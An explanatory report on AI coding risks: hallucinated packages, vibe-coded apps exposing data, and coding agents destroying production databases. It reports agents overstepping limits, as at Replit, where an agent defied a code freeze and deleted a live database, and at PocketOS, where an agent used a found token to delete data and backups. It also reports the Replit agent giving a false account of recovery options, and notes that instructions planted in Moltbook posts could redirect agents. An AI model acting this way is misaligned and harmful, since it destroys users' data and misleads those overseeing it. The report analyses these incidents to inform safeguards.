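An allow-list is the most reliable of the four, because it blocks an unapproved name whether or not anyone has registered it. But it takes work to maintain, and it delays developers who need a new package. Spracklen and colleagues consider a list based on popularity more effective than a copy of the registry, but still crude. Popularity can also mislead, since huggingface-cli had 30,000 downloads even though it was empty. Durnas recommends checking who published a package and when, which would also have helped with tabula.

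Ordinary code review may come too late, because the developer has probably installed a new package and run its installation script before a reviewer reads the line that adds it. An agent with what *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026) calls "autonomous install rights" may have done so without anyone's approval. Turning off installation scripts, as *package security defenses for ai agents* (2026) recommends, removes that immediate danger, but malicious code can still run when the program uses the package.

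Churilov's figures allow a rough estimate of whether checking is worth the effort. About 4% of suggested packages were invented, about 1% of invented names were registered within six months, and one in 25 of those registrations was known to contain malware. The chance that a suggestion leads to known malware is about 0.04 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.000016, or one in 60,000. If an attack cost a company $1 million, the average loss would be $16 per suggestion, and a check that caught 60% of malicious packages would save almost $10. A minute spent looking at the publisher costs $1 if the developer earns $60 an hour.

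The estimate assumes that models suggest the registered names as often as the others and that the 22 uninspected packages are harmless. Even if the risk were a fifth as high, the check would still be worth doing. Developers can also skip it for packages they already know, which make up most of a model's recommendations.

### When a developer or an agent installs the package

Suppose a developer asks a chatbot for a package and installs the malicious one it names. Checking the publisher would probably have exposed the package, and the chatbot had no power to install anything, so this counts as overreliance under the two questions from earlier. If the attacker had built a convincing project page and waited a year, a developer who checked competently might have found nothing wrong and been deceived despite taking reasonable care.

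If an agent is asked to correct spelling in the documentation and installs the same package, the fault is excessive agency, because the task didn't require installing anything. The user had no reason to expect a new package, let alone check one.

An agent that builds new programs needs to install packages, but not to choose them freely from millions of names. Its developers could restrict it to an allow-list or require approval before it adds anything new. If they did neither because they trusted the model to name real packages, they both over-relied on it and gave it too much autonomy.

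Asking the user to confirm a download only helps if the user checks the package first. Before npm's "npx" command downloads a missing package, it shows the package's name and asks whether to proceed. Eriksen expects most people to press "y", as agents do. A plausible name gives them little reason to refuse, but the prompt could also show that a stranger had published the package four days earlier.

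## Applications published without anyone reading the code

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in early 2025. *VibeGuard* (2026) describes it as telling a model in ordinary language what a program should do, letting the model write it and mostly skipping line-by-line review. Some companies now sell tools that also publish the finished program on the web. Someone who can't read code can therefore run a service that stores customers' addresses and payment records, and the service may launch before anyone has read its code.

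### Lovable and the missing access rules

Lovable, a Swedish company, sells a tool that builds websites and apps from written requests. The tool writes the part of the app that runs in the visitor's browser. Customers connect the app to a database for accounts, payments and other stored data, typically one hosted by another company, Supabase.

On a conventional website, the browser sends requests to the company's server, where a program determines what the visitor may see and fetches only that. In Lovable's apps, the browser sends requests directly to the database, with a key that any visitor can find in the page's code. The key is meant to be public because rules in the database, called row-level security policies, are supposed to control which rows of a table each visitor may read or change.

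Suppose a to-do app keeps everyone's tasks in one table.

| Owner | Task |
|---|---|
| Ada | Call the bank |
| Ada | Renew passport |
| Ben | Book blood test |

When Ada signs in, the app requests her tasks from the database. Anyone can view a request like this in the browser's developer tools, change it to cover every task, and resend it. The policy determines which tasks the database returns.

| | No policy | Policy: anyone may read | Policy: signed-in owners may read their own rows |
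|---|---|---|---|
| Ada opens the app | Ada's two tasks | Ada's two tasks | Ada's two tasks |
| A stranger asks for every task | All three tasks | All three tasks | Nothing |

Ada sees the same screen in all three cases, and so does the person who built the app. The builder could click every button without noticing that Ben's blood test is public, because the flaw appears only when someone sends a request that the app itself never sends.

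Even an owner-only policy can be too loose, because it covers whole rows. If Ada could edit her own row, and that row also recorded whether she had paid for the app, she could mark herself as paid. Matt Palmer, who discovered the problem in Lovable's apps and works for its competitor Replit, therefore recommends keeping sensitive and ordinary data in separate tables (Palmer, *CVE-2025-48757*, 2025).

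Palmer found the first case on 20 March 2025 in Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. Palmer changed one request and obtained the email addresses of about 500 users. Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reports that Palmer and a colleague wrote a script the next day to scan other Lovable apps. The script visited the home pages of 1,645 apps in Lovable's public showcase, collected the requests each page sent and rewrote them to request all the data. In 170 apps, or 10.3%, the database returned data it should have protected, including names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services such as Google Maps. The script never logged in or went past the home page, so it probably missed some exposed apps.

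### Lovable's response

Lovable first told Palmer there was no issue. Palmer says Lovable then deleted its posts about it and temporarily took Linkable down. On 24 March, Lovable acknowledged an email about the wider scan but never answered it. On 14 April, another engineer announced on X that they had "hacked" several of the showcase sites and found people's debts and home addresses in 47 minutes.

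That month Lovable told its users that a website they built with the service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", according to Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*. In the same series of posts, it suggested a human security review for sensitive data. On 24 April it released a security scan that checked only whether a table had a policy, so the scan would have approved the to-do app whose policy let anyone read everything.

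Palmer went back to Linkable a month later, when a Lovable employee was maintaining it. The site now had a policy for signed-in users. Palmer removed the sign-in details from a request and was able to read everyone's data and add a new record marked "paid". Palmer published the flaw on 29 May. Lovable responded that it was "not yet where we want to be in terms of security" and would keep improving.

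Lovable also disputes that the flaw is its own. The US government's vulnerability database marks the entry as disputed, on the grounds that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application" (NVD, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, 2025). The entry kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute still recorded the dispute in April 2026 and gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10 (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-48757*, 2025).

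Lovable's argument has some merit. The database belonged to the customer, and the generated pages may have contained no mistakes. Supabase turned on row-level security by default for tables created in its dashboard, but owners had to turn it on themselves for tables created in other ways. Palmer suspected that many customers didn't understand the setting.

But customers bought the tool because they didn't know how to do this work, and Lovable had told them they didn't need to. Publishing an exposed app was still overreliance by the two earlier questions, since one altered request would have revealed the flaw. The customers were less to blame than that suggests because, like Moffatt, they relied on a company's statement about its own service.

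The assurance also discouraged checking. Going by the scan, about one app in ten was exposed. If an expert charged $100 to test an app and caught 90% of such flaws, the test would be worth buying whenever a leak cost more than 100 / (0.1 × 0.9), or about $1,100. A customer who believed the app was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure" would have put the risk far below one in ten and skipped the test.

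Alex Stamos, then security chief at SentinelOne, told Albergotti that it's possible to safely connect users directly to a database, but that "the odds of doing it correctly are extremely low". Albergotti thought Lovable's real mistake was to promise security while leaving customers to provide it, and suggested that such companies run customers' apps in a restricted environment that limits the damage the apps can do.

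The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes a Lovable-built education app whose login check worked backwards, giving strangers full access and blocking people who had signed in. The flaw exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. The researcher who found it reported it to Lovable's support desk, which closed the ticket without replying. The first person to log in should have noticed the problem, so either nobody tried logging in or the app's ordinary pages didn't depend on that check.

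### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment. It attracted a lot of attention in late January 2026, and its founder wrote on X, "I didn't write a single line of code". Somebody may still have read the code, but the founder also said they had "vibe-coded" the site.

Researchers at the security company Wiz browsed Moltbook as ordinary visitors and within minutes found its Supabase key in the page's code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the key would have been harmless with row-level security, but Moltbook had none, so anyone who sent the key had administrator access to the database. The database held about 1.5 million access tokens, each enough to take over an agent's account, along with 35,000 email addresses and the private messages from 4,060 conversations. Some messages contained keys to OpenAI's services, which the agents' owners pay for.

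The researchers could also edit other people's posts on Moltbook. This was more dangerous than vandalism because thousands of agents read the posts. An attacker could have added instructions to a popular post in the hope that agents would follow them.

Moltbook reacted much faster than Lovable had. Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and the team closed the last hole under three hours later, at 01:00, after four rounds of fixes. The first protected the tables that held tokens and owners' email addresses, and the second protected private messages and votes. Wiz then found that anyone could still edit posts, and after the third fix it found another open table with 29,631 email addresses.

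The comparison makes Moltbook look slightly better than it should, because Moltbook had one database to repair and controlled it, whereas Lovable's customers each had their own. The site looked the same after each of the four rounds of fixes, so the team could tell little from the outside about what it had left open. It learned of the remaining vulnerabilities because Wiz kept testing.

Wiz, which sells security products, traces the exposure to a single setting and says AI tools don't yet reason about access controls for developers. Its account doesn't establish whether anyone malicious got in before Wiz did. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same flaw, so it wasn't hard to find.

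### How often generated code has flaws

Researchers found the problems with Lovable's showcase and Moltbook because they were looking for that kind of mistake. A broader search by the Israeli security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps, pages and other assets made with tools from Lovable, Replit and two other companies. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). That is 1.3%, well below Palmer's 10.3%, but Red Access counted only corporate data, and many of the 380,000 assets were presumably meant to be public and contained nothing sensitive.

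Laboratory tests can measure code before anyone repairs or discards it. They need to score whether code works separately from whether it is secure, because people discard code that won't run but publish insecure code that does. Researchers at Georgetown University ran a simple test of this kind in 2024 on five models, including GPT-4. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reports that about 48% of the samples compiled but contained a bug that an automated checker flagged, and 30% passed the checker. Of the samples that were either flagged or passed, therefore, about 62% were insecure.

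Models have since become far better at writing code that compiles, but security has improved much less in tests by Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) reports that the average pass rate rose from 55% in 2025 to 56% in Veracode's 2026 report, which covers more than 100 models over four rounds of testing. Larger models did no better than small ones. Models that reason before answering passed 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the others.

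An average over so many models can stay flat while the best ones improve. GPT-5.5 led the summer 2026 round with 68%, but six of the eleven models scored between 50% and 53%. In late October, after GPT-6 arrived, Claude and GPT-6 ranked highest, but generated code still frequently failed security checks and progress was slow (Fadilpašić, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, 2026).

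These figures are for prompts that don't mention security. Asking for secure code seems to help only slightly. In *Broken by Default* (2026), explicit security instructions lowered the average share of vulnerable code by four percentage points, to 60.8%.

*Broken by Default* used a stricter method than most studies. Many tests look for patterns that often signal a flaw, which can raise false alarms. This study used a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, to find specific inputs that would trigger each flaw. It proved 1,055 flaws exploitable this way, and when the researchers ran seven of them as real programs, six crashed. Six commercial and open scanners together missed 97.8% of the proven flaws, so a clean scan is poor evidence that code is free of flaws of this kind. However, a flaw proven exploitable in a short piece of code may not be exploitable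 in a full application, where other code may block the dangerous input.

When the researchers asked the same models to review the code, the models recognised 70 of 89 proven flaws in their own work. By default, the models in this study wrote a flaw into 55.8% of samples. If reviews caught flaws at the same rate and someone correctly repaired each one caught, about 12% of samples would still be flawed. That is a large improvement for one more request, but the estimate is optimistic, since Copilot missed many flaws when Mousavi and colleagues asked it for a security review. A model that also flags sound code would waste some of the time it saves. Reviewing a page's code also doesn't help much if the mistake is a missing policy in a separate database.

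AI-generated code looks more secure in real projects than in tests. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 GitHub files that credited an AI tool. A scanner found at least one weakness in 12.1% of the files, with the highest rates in Python. Developers may have corrected some of the code before publishing it, and scanners miss many weaknesses. The mix of tasks also matters, because a file that sets the colour of a button is unlikely to leak data. If a quarter of files did something risky and models got 45% of those wrong, about 11% of all files would have a flaw, so the GitHub figure doesn't contradict Veracode's 45%.

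### Counting vulnerabilities in published software

Researchers at Georgia Tech have tried to count confirmed flaws that came from an AI tool, rather than the possible weaknesses that scanners find. Their tracker, *Vibe Security Radar*, starts with a public security advisory and finds the change that fixed the flaw. It then looks up the earlier change that introduced the faulty lines and checks it for an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author credit or a bot's email address. A language model then judges whether that change caused the flaw, so the count depends partly on unconfirmed model output. The researchers acknowledge on the tracker's site that the model may misclassify borderline cases.

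By 20 March 2026 the researchers had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories. They rated 14 as critical and 25 as high risk, according to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*. The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March (Infosecurity Magazine, *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*).

The rise doesn't show that generated code is getting worse, because people were also publishing far more of it. The count includes only flaws that someone has discovered, reported and fixed. Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March, but its popularity was growing rapidly, and it adds an identifying signature that code copied from a chat window lacks. Developers also mix their own lines with a model's, and *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to attribute changes to either.

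Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, told The Register that the true number was probably five to ten times higher. Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, agent software that had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be heavily vibe-coded. The researchers could link only about 20 of the advisories to AI, because most traces of AI had disappeared from the code's history.

Zhao also warned against reading the low total as good news. Claude Code alone wrote more than 4% of public changes on GitHub. If AI had caused only 74 of some 50,000 vulnerabilities, its code would have to be far safer than people's, and Zhao didn't find that credible.

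The choice of denominator explains part of the gap. On 24 March the tracker's dashboard listed 78 cases among 46,831 advisories, but only 24% of those advisories, about 11,200, came with a fix that the researchers could trace (Georgia Tech SSLab, *Vibe Security Radar*). The 78 cases are 0.7% of the traceable advisories, compared with 0.17% of the total. Multiplying 0.7% by Zhao's factor of five to ten gives 3.5% to 7%, which is close to Claude Code's share of changes. This estimate is too rough to show whether AI tools cause more or less than their share of flaws, because many of the advisories concern code that is years older than the tools, and Claude Code is only one of those tools.

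The tracker also misses most of the applications that people publish without reading the code. It needs a public advisory and public code, and Moltbook's code was private. The 170 exposed apps in Lovable's showcase share one entry in the government's database.

Vibe-coded products can also fail for reasons other than their code. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published a version of Claude Code that included a file with the product's entire source, about 512,000 lines. *VibeGuard* calls this a direct example of a vibe-coded product failing, because the product's development lead had said that Claude Code wrote all of the lead's own contributions. But that statement doesn't establish that a model made the packaging mistake, and people made such mistakes long before they used models to write code.

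### Comparison with code that people write

The 2025 edition of OWASP's older *Top 10* for web applications has an extra section for risks that didn't make the top ten. One of them is *X03:2025 Inappropriate Trust in AI Generated Code ("Vibe Coding")*. This title describes overreliance almost exactly, although OWASP had by then dropped "overreliance" as a heading in its list for language models.

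The lead author, Tanya Janca, argued for the entry. Colleagues objected that their data set had "literally zero data" to support it, Janca recounts in Stack Overflow's *Making the OWASP top ten in the vibe code era*. They eventually agreed to include it to raise awareness, and to be open about the lack of data. *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list* reports that, according to Janca, OWASP had no data showing that AI-generated code causes significantly more risk than human-written code, but relied on professional experience and community feedback.

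The data set could hardly have shown a difference. It covers nearly three million applications, but it comes mainly from security testers and the makers of scanning tools, who record the kind of weakness they found but not who or what wrote the code. Janca would prefer companies' reports on their own security incidents, which could show whether a developer, an AI assistant or an outside package introduced the flaw, but companies rarely share them.

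Janca, who teaches secure coding, also describes a case where expertise didn't help. Janca had an AI tool translate 80 teaching examples into another programming language, then ran out of time to read them all. In front of a client, the class reached example 64 and found that the tool had removed the error handling and made the program print its internal details on the screen, which Janca had just told them never to do.

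Comparisons with human code are few and mixed. *VibeGuard* cites a December 2025 analysis by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, that found roughly 1.7 times more issues in AI-generated code. An "issue" can be much less serious than a security hole, and people may give models different work from what they do themselves. Controlled studies of assisted programmers avoid this difference in tasks. One found more insecure answers with an assistant, and others found no significant harm.

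People also have a poor record with access rules. Broken access control is first on OWASP's web list and has been on it since 2003, before language models wrote code. Jeff Williams, who created the list, says that "almost nobody tests access control". Janca says that Katie Paxton-Fear, a tester, has found a fault in access control or login checks in every API she has ever tested. Nobody appears to have run Palmer's script on a similar set of sites that people wrote by hand, so it is unclear whether the 10.3% is worse than the human figure or about the same.

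Even if novices using AI tools exposed data in the same share of their apps as professionals, more data would be exposed because more apps would be published. Suppose professionals publish 1,000 apps a year and expose data in 10% of them. If novices publish another 9,000 with the same rate of mistakes, the number of apps that expose data rises from 100 to 1,000. Without the tools, most of those 9,000 apps would not exist, so they would leak no data, but nobody could use them either.

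Zhao advises reviewing a model's code as thoroughly as a junior developer's. This is sensible for people who can read code, but it doesn't help most of Lovable's customers. Wiz suggests instead that AI tools turn on row-level security by default. This would prevent the exposure and also make a missing policy noticeable. With security on and no policy written, the database returns nothing, so Ada would open the to-do app and find an empty list. The builder would see at once that something was wrong and ask the tool to fix it. If the tool then wrote a policy that let anyone read every row, Ada's tasks would come back and the app would look finished, but the data would be exposed again.

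## Agents that damaged production systems at Replit and Amazon

Lovable's tool exposed its customers' data but didn't destroy it. A coding agent that can run commands can also delete data, including data in production, the live system that users depend on. Agents deleted production data belonging to a customer of the coding service Replit in 2025 and to the software company PocketOS in 2026. At Amazon, an agent reportedly caused a 13-hour interruption. Most public information about these incidents comes from angry customers, anonymous employees and companies defending themselves. These sources disagree most about what access an agent had and who was supervising it, which are the facts that determine whether an incident counts as overreliance or excessive agency.

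### The deletion at Replit

Replit lets people build and publish apps by typing requests to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was using it to make an app for SaaStr, a company he founded that runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. After about nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin wrote on 18 July that the deletion had happened the day before, in a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*.

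Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program or its data, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the project also had a file of standing instructions that barred changes without explicit permission and required the agent to show each proposed change first. The agent still ran "npm run db:push", a script that usually makes a database's structure match the program's code. It later wrote that it had "panicked" because the database appeared to be empty.

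That explanation is weak evidence, because a language model can write a plausible motive that had nothing to do with the command. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion itself in a post quoted by LatestLY and called it "unacceptable".

The agent could reach the live records because Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and real use. An agent that builds an app needs permission to change test data, and with only one database, that permission let it delete everything. SaaStr calls this the biggest issue and admits it had never imagined that testing and real use would share a database.

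Lemkin had no reliable way to stop the agent while he kept using it. His freeze was text that the model processed along with the rest of its input, and SaaStr says that Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce. He also couldn't discuss a plan with the agent in a mode that kept it from editing the app. Only Replit could have enforced the freeze, by making the database reject the command, as OWASP advises.

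Lemkin had some warning. In the same post of 18 July, he complained that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes", yet he kept working with real records in the app. One could say he relied too much on the agent following instructions. But he didn't accept the command that deleted the database, and he had forbidden it as clearly as he could.

### What the agent wrote about recovery

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit could not roll back databases. Both statements were wrong. Lemkin reported on 18 July that he had tried the rollback and it had worked.

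The Stack observed that Lemkin seemed to believe the agent, although Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr says the false information "nearly convinced us" that the data was gone for good. The engineer Jack Vanlightly points out that Lemkin got the data back by going against the agent's advice.

This was a separate failure from the deletion. The agent only wrote text, so narrower permissions would not have prevented it, but checking the documentation would have revealed the mistake. Lemkin was over-relying on the agent for as long as he believed it. The harm was small because he soon stopped believing it.

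It could have been much larger. Suppose rebuilding the records would have taken 50 hours and trying the rollback took ten minutes. Even if Lemkin had been 95% sure the agent was right that the rollback would fail, trying it would have saved him two and a half hours on average, fifteen times as long as the attempt took. He also had good reason to be less sure than that, since the agent had just run a command he had forbidden.

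SaaStr calls the false statement a "lie", in quotation marks, and part of an attempt to conceal the deletion. It also gives a simpler explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A model without that information could easily produce a confident wrong answer. The user needs to check the agent's statement under either explanation.

### Replit's changes

Within 72 hours, according to SaaStr, Masad announced separate databases for development and production, with the agent confined to the development database by default. Replit also promised one-click restoration, a planning mode that couldn't change anything, and agent access to Replit's documentation. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separation began as a beta release. SaaStr welcomed most of these changes but doubted that a planning mode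 would enforce a freeze.

Replit's agent can no longer modify a production database, according to the company's documentation. For most apps, it can look at a read-only copy of the live data. Changes to the database's structure take effect when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy, and waits for approval.

Some older apps took longer to fix. Under the previous system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin lost his database.

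The approval step also leaves some room for overreliance. If a user renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when Replit asks, Replit treats the old column as removed and drops its data. Someone who can't read code may well click through that question.

### Kiro and the AWS interruption

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has a coding agent called Kiro. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* (February 2026) described a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

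In parts of mainland China, the interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending. Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it can push a change, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026). In this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error.

Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Someone had wrongly set up a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a command typed by hand. It called the event extremely limited because it affected one service in one of 39 regions and no customer asked about it. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*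 reports that AWS called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

Amazon cited the misconfigured role as a reason not to blame AI, but the role closely fits what OWASP calls excessive permissions. Even if Amazon is right about the role, the agent could still have had too much power.

Amazon is right that a narrower role would also have stopped a careless engineer, but the broader role is probably riskier when an agent has it. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody wrote that step into it, whereas an agent can delete one partway through a small repair, and its operator may find out only afterwards.

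The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* also reports that AWS did not require peer review until after the incident. If so, Kiro had excessive autonomy as well as excessive permissions. If the engineers left it unsupervised because they trusted it too much, they also over-relied on it.

The accounts are compatible on these points, but neither shows whether anyone saw Kiro's plan before it ran. If an engineer read "delete and recreate the environment" and let it go ahead, that was the same kind of mistake as the reviewer's approval of the dropped column in the online shop. If nobody saw the plan, the incident was more like the one involving the agent that had no approval step.

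Amazon later required peer review for production access, among other safeguards. Correcting the wrong role would have been enough if that had been the only problem, so Amazon presumably also saw a weakness in letting one person proceed alone.

Several employees told the Financial Times that this was the second recent disruption with an Amazon AI tool at its centre. The Decoder names the tool in the other disruption as Amazon Q Developer. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false", and too little detail is public to classify the other reported disruption.

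### The outages on Amazon's retail website

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). On 5 March, shoppers lost access to the checkout, account information and product prices for six hours.

Three days earlier, the site had shown wrong delivery times when customers added items to their carts. Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders, and the site produced about 1.6 million errors. An internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as one of the primary contributors, according to a Business Insider passage quoted in *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*.

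Amazon's managers discussed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. The briefing document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents" that went back to the third quarter of 2025. Roytburg reports that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting and that the Financial Times saw both versions. Nobody has publicly explained the deletion, which may have corrected a mistake or protected the company's reputation.

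Amazon responded on 11 March that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI, because a user error had done more damage than Amazon's systems should have allowed.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. "Gen-AI assisted" can describe a change that an engineer wrote by hand after asking a chatbot a question, so the phrase doesn't contradict Amazon's denial about AI-written code. The briefing also covered several months, while Amazon was writing about outages within one week. The advice from the wiki may have caused the wrong delivery times on 2 March, but Amazon hasn't linked the two.

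As Amazon describes it, its incident is the clearest case of overreliance among these, because a person acted on wrong advice from the tool. Removing the tool's permissions would not have prevented this, since the tool only gave the advice.

It is less clear how the engineer should have checked. Opening the wiki might have confirmed the mistake, because the wiki was out of date. A useful check would have been to compare the advice with the running system or ask a colleague who knew it. Like Moffatt, the engineer relied on a company's information about its own affairs. A person who read the page without any AI might have made the same error, which supports Amazon's claim that AI wasn't the cause. But that person might also have noticed an old date or an unfamiliar system name, which a tool's short answer can leave out.

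Outsiders cannot classify the other changes in the briefing. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* lists causes such as bypassed authorisation requirements, data corruption and changes with a "high blast radius", meaning that one mistake breaks many things. These causes reflect weak deployment controls, which would let through a bad change whether a person or a model had written it.

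### The disputed sign-off rule

After the March meeting, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026), and in its 11 March post said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

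Amazon did tighten its procedures. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, wrote to staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. According to Roytburg, he promised "controlled friction" for changes to the site's most critical parts. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of its most important retail systems. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. If these rules applied to every change, with or without AI, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI.

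A review rule based on the importance of the system is probably better than one based on the use of AI. The engineer who followed the wiki advice may have made the change by hand and might not have thought of it as AI-assisted. A rule for AI-assisted changes also gives engineers a reason not to mention that they used a tool. Requiring two reviews for any change that affects the checkout would cover the change in either case.

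It also concentrates review effort where mistakes lose the most money. Suppose each of the 120,000 lost orders cost Amazon $5, for a total loss of $600,000, and a $100 review catches 60% of such mistakes. The review pays for itself if more than one change in 3,600 would cause a loss that size. On an internal page where a mistake costs $1,000, the review would pay for itself only if more than one change in six contained a mistake.

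A senior engineer's review helps only if the reviewer knows something the author of the change doesn't. A reviewer who consulted the same outdated wiki would have approved the same mistake. Experienced staff may also not have time to review so much code, and some software teams have stopped trying to.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026. Founder Jer Crane described the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

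The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when a login credential didn't work. It searched the files it could read and found a token, a string of characters that gives whoever holds it access to an account. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and needed no confirmation. The volume held the live data and its recent backups.

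*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the business was in chaos for 30 hours. Railway eventually recovered the data, then changed its service to delay deletions.

PocketOS already had the separation between test and live systems that Replit lacked, but the token bypassed it. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, and PocketOS hadn't realised that it could also delete data. A list of only the permissions PocketOS had deliberately given the agent would have omitted this token. To show the danger, the list has to include every password and token in any file the agent can open.

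Railway shares the responsibility because it issued tokens with far more permissions than their purpose required and kept backups on the same volume as the data. These permissions were excessive in OWASP's terms, regardless of who was at fault for them.

As at Replit, the agent wrote a confession, saying that it had guessed instead of verifying and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises some scepticism about details that come from the chatbot itself. But the confession shows that the agent could state the rules afterwards, so clearer rules might not have helped.

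### A live database mistaken for a test one

In July 2026 another agent mistook a live database for the test version and destroyed it. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the agent was running Claude Opus 5 and that backups saved only part of the data. Antipov treats the incident as a lesson about the consequences of unlimited access rights.

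In this case, unlike the others, the agent misidentified the database it was working on. Deleting a test database is often harmless and sometimes necessary. If the agent had asked for permission to reset the test database, a sensible developer might have agreed, and the agent would still have deleted the live data. An approval request protects the data in this situation only if it shows the address of the actual database, taken from the connection rather than the agent's description.

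### The two questions applied

The table lists answers to the two earlier questions for each incident, with separate rows where accounts differ or an incident involved more than one failure.

| Incident | Would a check have prevented it? | Would narrower powers have prevented it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit: deletion | Yes, of the command before it ran | Yes: no write access to live data | Excessive agency |
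| Replit: false advice on recovery | Yes: the documentation | No | Overreliance, soon corrected |
| Kiro, according to Amazon | Probably | Yes: a correctly configured role | Excessive agency |
| Kiro, according to the Financial Times | Probably | Yes: less autonomy | Excessive agency, plus overreliance if engineers trusted Kiro too much to supervise it |
| Amazon retail: advice from an old wiki | Yes, if it went beyond the wiki | No | Overreliance |
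| Amazon retail: other AI-assisted changes | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |
| PocketOS | Yes, of the request before it ran | Yes: a token limited to domains | Excessive agency |
| Live database mistaken for a test one | Yes, of the database's address | Yes: access to test data only | Excessive agency |

Both answers are yes, or probably yes, in five of the eight rows. This is almost inevitable when an agent does the damage itself. Every destructive command is model output before it runs, so in principle somebody could have read it and objected. The agent also needs the power to run it. The answers differ only when a person carries out the last step, as the engineer at Amazon did.

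Classifying the mixed cases requires knowing whether anyone accepted the output. Lemkin clearly didn't accept the deletion. At PocketOS, the command ran within seconds, before anyone could consider it. The Kiro case depends on what the engineers saw, which Amazon's public statements don't show, though its logs may.

All of these incidents are arguably indirect overreliance, because somebody trusted an agent enough to put live data within its reach. That description fits an engineer who deliberately lets Kiro work unsupervised. It fits PocketOS poorly, because nobody there knew what the token could do, so nobody could have decided to trust the agent with that power.

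### Which fix would have worked

Separating the test and live databases would have saved Lemkin's records, and Replit was right to start with that change. Separation wasn't enough at PocketOS or for the developer in July, because both agents could get from the test system to the live one. It works only if none of the credentials the agent has, or might find, give access to the live system.

Narrower access would have prevented every incident in which an agent itself acted, and it works even when nobody is paying attention. It would not have helped with the advice on recovery or from the wiki.

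An enforced approval step would have worked at Replit, since Lemkin would have refused any change during the freeze. In the PocketOS case, if Railway's software had only asked for a second request to confirm the deletion, the agent could have sent that too. The confirmation has to come from a person, through a channel that the agent can't use. Railway's delay is useful because it gives people time to notice a deletion that no one approved.

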